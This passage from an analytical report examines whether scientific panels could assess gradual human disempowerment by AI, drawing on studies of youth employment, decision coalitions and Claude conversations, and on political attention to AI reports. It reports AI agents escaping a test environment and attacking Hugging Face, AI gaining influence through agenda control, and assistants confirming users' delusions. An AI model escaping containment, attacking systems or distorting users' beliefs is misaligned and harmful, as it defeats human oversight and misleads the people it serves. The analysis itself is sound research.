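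Legagneux and colleagues concluded that scientific output could not explain this gap. That is a little strong, since the yearly number of climate papers grew about two and a half times as fast as the number of biodiversity papers after 2006, which could explain some of the difference, but hardly a ratio of eight. Coverage of climate change also rose and fell with research output and funding, while coverage of biodiversity had almost no relation to either.

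Events probably mattered more. Legagneux and colleagues matched 14 of 17 peaks in climate coverage, but only 5 of 15 in biodiversity coverage, to events on a list they had drawn up beforehand. They suggested that biodiversity gets less coverage overall because its loss looks like a collection of local problems, it has no simple benchmark such as 1.5°C, and IPBES began more than 20 years after the IPCC and had less money.

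The ratio is uncertain because it depends on the search terms. Those for biodiversity were "biodiversity", "ecosystem services", "endangered species" and "IPBES", and an article about dying bees might contain none of them. Legagneux and colleagues acknowledged that their search had missed the considerable interest in an IPBES report on pollinators. Other terms, such as "species extinction" and "invasive species", gave similar results, so the gap is probably real even if the true ratio is below eight.

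The first response to the Global Assessment was weak, despite its striking number. WC Green Team's *Major US Newspapers Are Not Reporting on the UN’s Newest Climate Crisis* (2019) cites figures from the campaign group Public Citizen showing that 31 of the 50 largest American newspapers did not cover the report in print. The other 19 ran 48 pieces, 14 of them reprints. Only 3 of 26 prime-time news programmes on American television covered the report on the day of its release, according to Media Matters' *ABC, NBC, and MSNBC prime-time shows ignored landmark UN report on biodiversity*. In Britain, news of a royal baby kept the report off all but two national front pages, according to DW's *Urgent biodiversity loss warnings fall flat*.

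Campaigners made the American counts, which cover only the initial response. The counts also do not show that the Global Assessment did much worse than a comparable climate report. More than half of the largest American papers had left the IPCC's report on 1.5°C off their home pages, though counts of home pages and print editions are not directly comparable. The larger difference may have come later, when the school strikes kept the climate report in the news. The Guardian began a year-long series on extinction in September 2019, and one of its first articles used the million figure, according to IPBES's *Guardian Kicks off Year-Long Age of Extinction Initiative* (2019), but one newspaper's series was a small effort compared with protests by millions of people.

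Public Citizen also found that 67% of the American pieces connected the threatened species to climate change. This fits Downs's observation that a neglected issue can gain attention by being linked to a more prominent one. The connection may also have misled readers, because the assessment ranked climate change only third among the causes.

### The Kunming-Montreal framework

In December 2022, governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, with 4 goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. The best-known target is to protect 30% of the world's land and sea. Governments used the Global Assessment to justify the agreement, and the framework's opening quotes its finding that around one million species face extinction.

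It is much harder to show that the assessment changed what governments agreed. The Aichi targets were due to expire in 2020, so they would have negotiated replacements anyway. Campaigners were already calling for 30% protection before May 2019, and IPBES did not recommend a percentage. The new targets address all five main causes that the assessment ranked, but the Aichi targets had covered much of the same ground. The assessment probably strengthened the case for an ambitious agreement without determining its contents.

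Agreement is also a weak measure of success here. A UN review in 2020 found that the world had fully met none of the 20 Aichi targets. Under the new framework, governments again set their own national targets and face no penalty for missing them. IPBES informs these targets, whereas the ozone panels could inform limits that bound every party.

IPBES keeps a public record of its influence, but much of it consists of citations, such as 90 associations citing its pollination assessment in a campaign against pesticides. A more persuasive case is Nigeria, which, according to IPBES, endorsed a plan to protect pollinators after participants at a regional meeting reviewed the assessments on pollination and land degradation. Even there, the record does not show what Nigeria would have done otherwise. Narrower reports may still be easier to act on, because a single ministry, such as agriculture, can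 protect pollinators but cannot transform an economy.

### Disagreement about the value of nature

IPBES also faced a dispute about why nature matters. "Ecosystem services", the term in its name, means the benefits that people get from nature, such as clean water and pollination. In January 2018 Sandra Díaz, Unai Pascual and other IPBES researchers proposed in *Science* to use "nature's contributions to people" instead. They wanted more room for culture and for indigenous and local knowledge. IPBES's *Not Just Commodities* presented the proposal to the public.

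One objection to the older term is that it treats nature as a stock of capital that yields a flow of services. CHANS Lab (2018), a research group that supported the change, argued that some people do not accept this metaphor and that a broader term could include them. For instance, a community that regards a river as an ancestor may find it strange to call the river a service provider.

Many specialists in ecosystem services were unconvinced. Leon Braat answered in an editorial for the field's main journal, *Five reasons why the Science publication “Assessing nature’s contributions to people”* (2018), whose full title adds that the journal would not have accepted the paper. De Groot, Costanza and colleagues replied that thousands of local studies had already used the concept of ecosystem services to improve how people manage nature, and they wanted to keep both terms. According to *Welcoming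 different perspectives in IPBES* (2018), the two sides disagreed about whether the new framework could be called a "paradigm shift".

Writing in *Nature* that summer, the journalist Ehsan Masood described an "ideological conflict" (recounted in Neuteleers, Deliege and Jacobs, 2020). The phrase was probably too dramatic, since CHANS Lab also said it would keep using the older term where it worked. Some of the quarrel was about academic credit, but legitimacy was a real issue, because people are less likely to trust an assessment that describes their relationship with nature in terms they reject.

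IPBES kept both disputed terms, making the new one its main framework and treating ecosystem services as one way of understanding it. Governments did much the same in the Kunming-Montreal framework, which has a target to restore "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services".

The IPBES assessment of the diverse values of nature, whose summary governments approved in July 2022, took this approach further. It distinguished three kinds of value. Nature has instrumental value as a means to something people want, intrinsic value for its own sake, and relational value through people's ties to particular places and living things. The assessment described more than 50 valuation methods and explained what each could capture, without ranking the values themselves.

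They could still report firm findings about how people use these methods. Of the valuation studies they examined from 2010 to 2020, 74% focused on instrumental values, 20% on intrinsic values and 6% on relational values. Fewer than 5% of published studies reported that anyone had used the results in a policy decision. Governments could accept these findings while disagreeing about what nature is worth.

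This approach gives officials less direct help. Someone deciding whether to approve a dam would learn which values a study had left out, but not how much weight to give them. But it lets people agree on facts even when they disagree about values. People may similarly disagree about whether a comfortable life with little influence would be a loss. A panel could set out those views and still assess whether human influence was declining.

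## Whether a panel can reach consensus on gradual and diffuse harm

To state that AI is reducing human influence over institutions, a panel needs a way to measure influence, an earlier level to compare it with, evidence that AI caused the change, and enough agreement that the change is a harm. The ozone scientists had all four within three years of discovering the Antarctic hole. IPBES reached firm findings without a single measure of biodiversity. Research on gradual disempowerment falls short on all four, but by much less for some parts of the claim than for the whole.

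### Measure, baseline, cause and harm

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) state that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as "conceptual shorthand", and does not specify how influence is distributed among people. A society could score 0.5 because everyone had lost half of their influence or because half of the people had lost all of theirs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

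The baseline is missing because nobody recorded how much influence people had over their institutions before AI. Kulveit and colleagues assumed that institutions are "fairly aligned" with people. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that their argument requires enough alignment for people to correct institutions that go wrong. It adds that misjudging this alignment would affect every later step of the argument. If institutions already served most people badly, people might have less influence to lose to AI, and a panel might blame AI for a decline that began earlier.

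Competition, standardisation and centralisation can take influence away from people with or without AI, according to *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. For example, unions, churches and local newspapers once gave citizens a common voice, and any decline in them began long before chatbots. The author says that the framework rests largely on intuition and that nobody has tested it closely against past social changes. A panel would have to separate AI's contribution from these older trends.

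Researchers also disagree about what the harm is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares Kulveit and colleagues' relative and absolute disempowerment with three kinds that Bales proposed in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the main role in deciding humanity's future. Moon and Boudreaux use "human disenfranchisement" more narrowly to mean a fall in the number of people in decision-making roles, so two panel members could use the same word to mean different things. The people affected may not see any harm. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) links how people use AI to the agency they feel they gain from it.

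### The broad claim on the IPCC's grid

These gaps would limit what a panel could report under the IPCC's grid of evidence and agreement. For example, authors would have to rate the evidence that "AI is reducing human influence over institutions" as limited, because it consists mostly of theory, economic models and the partial comparison with oil states. Agreement is low because researchers dispute several of the premises. For that combination, the grid allows authors to report only the two terms, so the finding would read "limited evidence, low agreement" and be of little use to a minister.

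But the sentence combines several claims, and the IPCC asks its authors to judge linked findings separately. Three narrower claims cover much of what it says: that AI is lowering labour's share of national income, that officials are handing decisions to AI, and that people are coming to depend on AI for advice. The best data concern a still narrower question, whether AI has reduced employment among young workers. This question is a useful test because researchers still disagree about the cause, despite having a clear measure and a fairly good baseline.

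### Early-career employment

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 in the others. The researchers reported this as a gap of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. The gap is relative to employment growth in the other groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of the jobs disappeared.

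Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had hired fewer young people, with no sign that more young workers were leaving or losing their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. This difference is probably the best evidence that AI is involved.

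Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive, not causal. More and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points behind after the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may affect the jobs that graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

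In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had data on which employers had actually adopted AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users had done no better or worse in pay or hours than comparable non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The work itself had changed more, with about 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots reporting entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

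Employment fell among young Danes in exposed occupations, much as it had in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut young workers more than other workplaces had. This weakens the UN Panel's inference that different institutions had produced different results in the two countries, because the American figure compares occupations while the Danish null result compares adopters with non-adopters. When researchers compared occupations in both countries, they found a decline in both.

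The Danish study also has limits. Its records end in December 2024, before the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026. The study could also miss an effect that reached every firm in an occupation. For example, a company that hasn't adopted AI might still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list such anticipation among the weaknesses of studies that compare adopters with other firms.

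Remote work is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They point out that juniors who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so employers have less reason to hire them. Remote work and AI also affect largely the same occupations. The two rankings of exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

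This overlap makes it easy to mistake one cause for the other. When Lambert and Schindler examined each separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either kind of exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Other economists, quoted in Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026), also concluded that remote work had "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' difficulties.

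The timing partly supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an economics newsletter, points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Its author suggests that the two causes are connected, because remote work had already turned parts of junior jobs into routine computer tasks that AI could take over.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their comparison, however, the 18-point difference fell only to 15 points. Both teams may be right, since one counted people in jobs up to mid-2026 and the other measured juniors' share of hires up to 2025. Remote work also does not easily explain why the gap kept widening or why it is concentrated where AI does tasks outright. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on labour markets. AI has probably contributed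 to the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

A panel could turn this evidence into separate findings and rate each one. Employment of young workers in exposed American occupations has clearly fallen behind. The payroll data are good, and government data show the same direction. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also notes that other researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom have found similar results for hiring. The size of the gap depends on the source, so "medium evidence, high agreement" seems fair. The grid then lets authors state a confidence level, which could be high for the direction of the change and lower for the figure of 19%.

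There is a reasonable amount of evidence on whether AI caused most of the gap, but little agreement, and the grid has no fixed rule for that combination. "Low confidence" would be a defensible rating of the evidence, as it was in the IPCC's report on hurricanes. None of these studies measured whether the gap has reduced young people's influence over employers or governments.

### Labour's share of income

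Of the three narrower claims, only the one about labour's share of income has both an accepted measure and a long baseline, which come from national accounts. The employment studies cannot settle whether AI has begun to lower that share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted hiring rather than base pay, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in earnings. But labour's share can fall while pay stays the same. If output is 100 and workers receive 60, and AI raises output to 105 without raising total pay, labour's share drops to about 57%. The owners of capital would receive the whole gain, and studies of wages would find no effect.

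If the share did fall, a panel would still have to explain why, because trade, taxes and the market power of large firms can all change it. The economic forecasts that the UN Panel set side by side differ even more.

### Decisions by officials

The best available work on official decisions is a proposal for measuring them. Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the "decisive coalition", a group whose agreement is enough to settle a question. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems.

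A simple case shows what these measures would detect. Suppose a board of five decides by majority, so any of the ten possible groups of three members can settle a question. The table shows how many of these groups would include AI systems if some of the five seats went to AI.

| AI members | Groups of three with only people | Mixed groups | Groups of three with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
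| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, people still hold a majority, but they can decide without AI support only if all three of them agree. With three, the AI members can decide alone. The smallest coalition able to decide has three members throughout, so anyone who tracked only its size would see no change.

AI systems can also gain influence without holding a seat, by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux call this "agenda control". It is harder to observe, as are cases where an official formally makes the decision but approves whatever the software proposes. Counting coalitions from an organisation's written rules would miss both. A panel would need records of how often officials reject or change the software's recommendations.

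### Dependence on AI advice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of disempowerment in actual use of AI. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

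The researchers defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation in which the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would be rated severe.

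Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. The researchers estimated that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Potential rated moderate or severe appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

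Some users had acted on the advice, sending messages that the AI had written for them and later regretting it. A typical remark was "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People who like advice that weakens their judgement are unlikely to complain about it, which is one reason such harm could grow without attracting much attention.

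Anthropic develops Claude, so it has a commercial interest in how these results look, and it also controls the data. The findings are not flattering, and the researchers published the instructions they gave the rating model, but outsiders cannot easily check the ratings against private conversations. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time. That is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" is within one level of both "mild" and "severe".

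A more basic limit is that the study covers single conversations, while gradual disempowerment concerns institutions over decades. Sharma and colleagues suggest that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If people working with AI are faster but their work reflects their values less faithfully, economically important work could drift away from what people want. This connection is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

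*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal index of disempowerment for one person. The index is what the person could have achieved without the AI minus what they can expect to achieve while relying on it, both judged by their original goals. A positive result means that the advice has left them worse off. The index is hard to apply in practice because nobody observes what the person would have achieved without the advice. It also leaves out cases in which the AI changes the person's goals, which may be more worrying.

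The three narrower claims would be rated roughly as follows on the IPCC's grid, although other authors could reasonably move any of them by one step.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What the grid allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is lowering labour's share of income | Limited | Low | Only the terms for evidence and agreement |
| Officials are handing important decisions to AI | Limited | Medium | No fixed rule |
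| Some people let AI advice replace their own judgement | Medium | Medium | No fixed rule |

The last claim rates highest partly because the experiments on automation bias in the Safety Report support the same conclusion as the Claude study. It is also the claim least connected to institutions. Labour's share of income is more central to the argument and is the best measured, but research on it has not yet identified an effect of AI.

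### The case that the thesis is too speculative

Someone could accept all these ratings and still think gradual disempowerment does not belong in a consensus report. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most developed case against the thesis in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In his reading, their account has society sliding towards catastrophe with little opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He expects AI's path to branch or reverse, possibly through serious social conflict.

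This is a strong objection to any forecast that disempowerment will happen, but a weaker one to studying the mechanisms, because resistance also depends on the leverage people would be losing. The outcome may depend on whether they organise before or after they lose it, and a panel could usefully examine that question without predicting the answer.

The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned (pursues what people actually want), since people are often selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that society could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas the warning signs of a sudden takeover might come too late. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* considers gradual disempowerment a real problem but not an existential threat by itself.

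Disagreement over whether handing decisions to AI is bad is partly about values, which a panel could keep separate from the facts, as IPBES did. Whether society could respond in time is more of an empirical question, and it depends on whether anyone would notice the change. The example of young workers' employment suggests mixed prospects, because researchers noticed a gap within three years but still disagree about its cause.

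### Indicators and expert surveys

Other researchers think the subject could be assessed if someone collected the right data. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments and organisations track the share of people in decisive coalitions over time, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people if they had to. This last idea is perhaps the most practical, since an agency could switch off its software for a week and see whether its staff could still process claims.

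The *Canaries* researchers already publish an indicator of this general kind, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses ADP data to report employment by experience and exposure to AI. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website devoted to gradual disempowerment, aims to gather indicators for the economy, culture and society in one place. After five or ten years, series like these would supply the baseline that is now missing.

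Indicators can also give a false sense of precision. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, lists observable signs that institutions are losing human capacity and models how long the loss would take to become irreversible. The model assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year, but the supporting studies concern other settings. One found that organisations lost 5% to 15% of their knowledge during outsourcing, and another that people relying on AI lost 10% to 15% of a skill each month. At 10% a month, about 72% of the skill would be gone after a year, so the two studies hardly support the same figure. Sahoo did test rates from 3% to 15% a year. A panel could use such a model to explore possibilities, but it should not report the resulting dates as findings.

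An indicator also tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. If a law required a person in every decisive coalition, agencies could comply by employing someone to approve everything. Any count of human decision-makers would therefore need to be paired with a second figure, such as how often they disagree with the AI.

For questions that data cannot yet answer, a panel could use a structured survey of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks anonymously and gave their reasons, then saw one another's answers and could revise their own. This process reduces pressure to conform, which the IPCC's guidance warns about, and separates real disagreement from misunderstandings of definitions.

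The results suggest that experts take structural causes seriously. "Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to deploy AI, tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks but not among the five most severe. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10%.

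These numbers summarise beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has checked them against actual frequencies. The survey also suits sudden harm better than slow harm. It covered only the next five years and illustrated "catastrophic" with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, alongside less tangible outcomes such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A panel interested in gradual disempowerment would have to ask about the next 20 or 30 years and define in advance the loss of influence experts should imagine. It could also ask for estimates under each of the Safety Report's scenarios for AI progress, with and without the kind of public resistance Jedlička expects.

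### The effect of requiring consensus

Oppenheimer, Brysse and their colleagues criticised the IPCC for leaning towards caution when it sought agreement. This caution may be a bigger problem for slow harms than for other risks, because slow harms stay small in aggregate figures for years. In the ADP data, the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for about 57% of employment among workers aged 22 to 25, so a fall of 11% there took about 6 percentage points off employment in that age group. But the age group made up less than a tenth of the sample, so the effect on total employment was under 0.6 points, during a period when the total grew by about 6%. A panel that required a visible effect on national employment would have had none to report, and it would have been accurate, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no evidence of widespread displacement.

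Dividing the work among specialists creates another difficulty. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit describes how people who study one part of society often rely on another part to solve the problem. An economist may assume that the state will redistribute income, and a political scientist may assume that culture will keep the state responsive. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but each depends on another institution that still needs people. If a panel's economists, political scientists and sociologists wrote separate chapters with such assumptions, they could all sincerely agree that the risk was small.

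If a panel dropped the requirement for consensus altogether, it would need another way to leave out most of the many speculative claims about AI. A report that included every plausible warning would be hard to distinguish from advocacy, and one prominent false alarm could damage the report's authority for years.

Panel members could agree on how good the evidence for gradual disempowerment is more easily than they could agree that it is happening or will happen. Requiring the latter would exclude the subject for the foreseeable future. An economist who rejects the whole thesis could still sign a statement that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, that the cause is in dispute, and that governments have no accepted way to track how many of their decisions people still make. The rules of both AI bodies already allow them to report disagreement in this way.

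## Whether the AI reports have held political attention

Newspapers covered the AI reports when they came out, and some of the same ideas appeared in laws and codes. But AI became a leading political subject in the second half of 2026 mainly because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the measures governments then discussed were meant to prevent more break-ins, and few had much to do with slow harm.

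Nobody appears to have counted articles about the reports, or mentions of them in parliaments, as researchers have done for newspaper coverage of climate change. The evidence consists of individual articles, official texts and speeches, which can show that a finding reached a particular audience, but not how far it spread or whether the report made a difference.

### Press coverage

The first edition of the Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, two days after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a sharp fall in American technology shares. The report had to compete for attention with this larger AI story from its first day.

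Two technology sites differed in their coverage of the second edition in February 2026. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German site heise online, covered jobs and human autonomy as well as cyberattacks, and explained automation bias. Its claim that AI was increasingly impairing people's ability to make informed decisions was stronger than the underlying studies support. *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, from the Canadian site BetaKit, concentrated on new capabilities, scams, cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes, and left out jobs and autonomy. Deepfakes were already in the news because Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, had been producing them, while a gradual loss of skill had no such link to current events.

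The press covered structural findings more widely in July, probably because the UN Panel had given them more space. A Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, included the concentration of computing power and a "gradual erosion of information integrity". The Indian Express devoted much of its article to countries' dependence on foreign technology and quoted the warning about authoritarian capture. Business Standard, also Indian, listed a possible shift of wealth from labour to capital. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* led with the pace of AI but also mentioned unequal access. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave more attention to the evidence dilemma in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

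The structural findings these articles reported were mostly about which countries and companies control AI. That subject is easy to present as a contest between countries, and Indian readers have an obvious interest in it. Reuters, Engadget and The Indian Express all left out the full-automation scenario, in which labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The Indian Express first reported that the United States had 75% of "global AI computing capacity", and explained only further down that the figure covered just the 500 largest known AI clusters.

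Seven articles are too few to establish a pattern. They also reported the publications as news, so they cannot show whether interest lasted beyond the first few weeks.

### Declarations, codes and laws

The Safety Report's second edition came out in time for the AI summit in New Delhi, but the summit's declaration mentions neither the report nor any scientific panel. The full text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. When the declaration came out, 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Both the United States and China signed.

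The declaration consists largely of voluntary initiatives to spread access to AI. It treats the effect on workers as a question of skills, offers guiding principles on retraining, and describes wide adoption as having "unprecedented potential" for development. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United States had refused to sign at the Paris summit a year earlier, and she took its support this time as a sign that the text suited the AI industry. It is also possible that 90 governments could agree only on things that none of them opposed. Either way, publishing an assessment shortly before the summit did not get its findings into the agreement.

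The UN Panel had a more secure place on the agenda in Geneva because its mandate requires it to present its report to the Global Dialogue. At the launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and said the Dialogue would begin to turn the science into shared action. But the Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its first meeting does not seem to have produced any commitment that depends on a particular finding.

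The Safety Report's clearest influence on policy is probably in California. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned a group of academics to advise on advanced AI. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, drew on the Safety Report's first edition and its three categories of risk, including systemic risk. The state law that followed in September was narrower, defining a catastrophic risk by what could happen in a single incident, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Gradual disempowerment could never meet this definition, however serious it became, because it would not happen in a single incident. Lawmakers had reasons for the narrow wording, since companies need to know when they have broken a law, but it left systemic risk out of the statute.

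The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is similar. It names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks to society, which leaves some room for slower ones. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so the drafters had access to the evidence he had assembled. But his role also makes it impossible to separate the Safety Report's influence from his own.

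### The agent incidents and what followed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other incidents involving agents became public over the following weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The Safety Report's second edition appears |
| 1 July | The UN Panel publishes its *Preliminary Report* |
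| 6–7 July | Governments meet for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes a brief on the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 September | Bengio addresses the UN Security Council |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord |
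| 13 October | About 400 scientists call for an international oversight body |

The arguments people made in the autumn suggest that the UN Panel's report did not start the attention, even though it came out ten days before the attack. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* began with the agents' attacks and called the time "a moment of global awakening". The scientists' letter, described in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, asked for common standards for containing AI systems and a registry of security incidents. It also proposed that developers initially keep their most advanced models disconnected from outside networks.

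Bengio, the scientist who leads both bodies, told an interviewer in November that he now expected things could go wrong earlier. To explain the change, he cited the Hugging Face attack and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, but not the findings of either assessment, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. If even he explains his concern through events, politicians are unlikely to have become concerned mainly because of the reports.

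The companies also competed for attention. Amodei's essay called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. CNA noted that the White House accord committed its signatories to voluntary safety measures with no formal way to enforce them. An executive warning about his own products is more newsworthy than 40 experts agreeing on a text. When Business Standard covered the UN report in July, much of the article compared it with an essay Amodei had published the month before.

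The assessments did help sustain political attention once it existed. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the UN Panel's first thematic brief, which reached world leaders as they gathered in New York. The brief treated the attack as evidence about how companies train AI agents, as well as a failure of basic security. This interpretation was disputed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued that the recent incidents were primarily engineering failures. An official panel with members from every region can give governments a considered answer to such a dispute faster than a treaty conference could.

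Two editions of the Safety Report had also examined what a system would need to escape control, so experts had terms and evidence ready when agents behaved that way. They have no comparable preparation for a slow loss of human influence, and the second edition covered even passive loss of control only in a footnote.

A few developments in November suggest that alarm about faster AI risks can draw attention to slower ones. On 16 November, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They warned that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI, and asked for stronger testing and human oversight of uses that would be difficult to reverse. Their warning is closer to gradual disempowerment than anything in the White House accord.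 The statement fits Downs's observation that a neglected issue can become attached to a prominent one, although the advisers might have written it even if the incidents had not happened.

Voters may also draw political attention to AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. People who live near a data centre can oppose it without an assessment or a disaster to prompt them. Few other parts of a slow structural change are as easy to see.

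### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already gives a panel of independent experts a formal way to raise problems with officials. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Bengio is a member of this panel too.

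Under *Article 90*, published by the European Commission, the experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Models with systemic risk face stricter duties. An alert must set out the facts and reasons and give a point of contact at the company that provides the model. At least a simple majority of the panel must support it, according to Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which reproduces the detailed rules. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs the support of at least 31.

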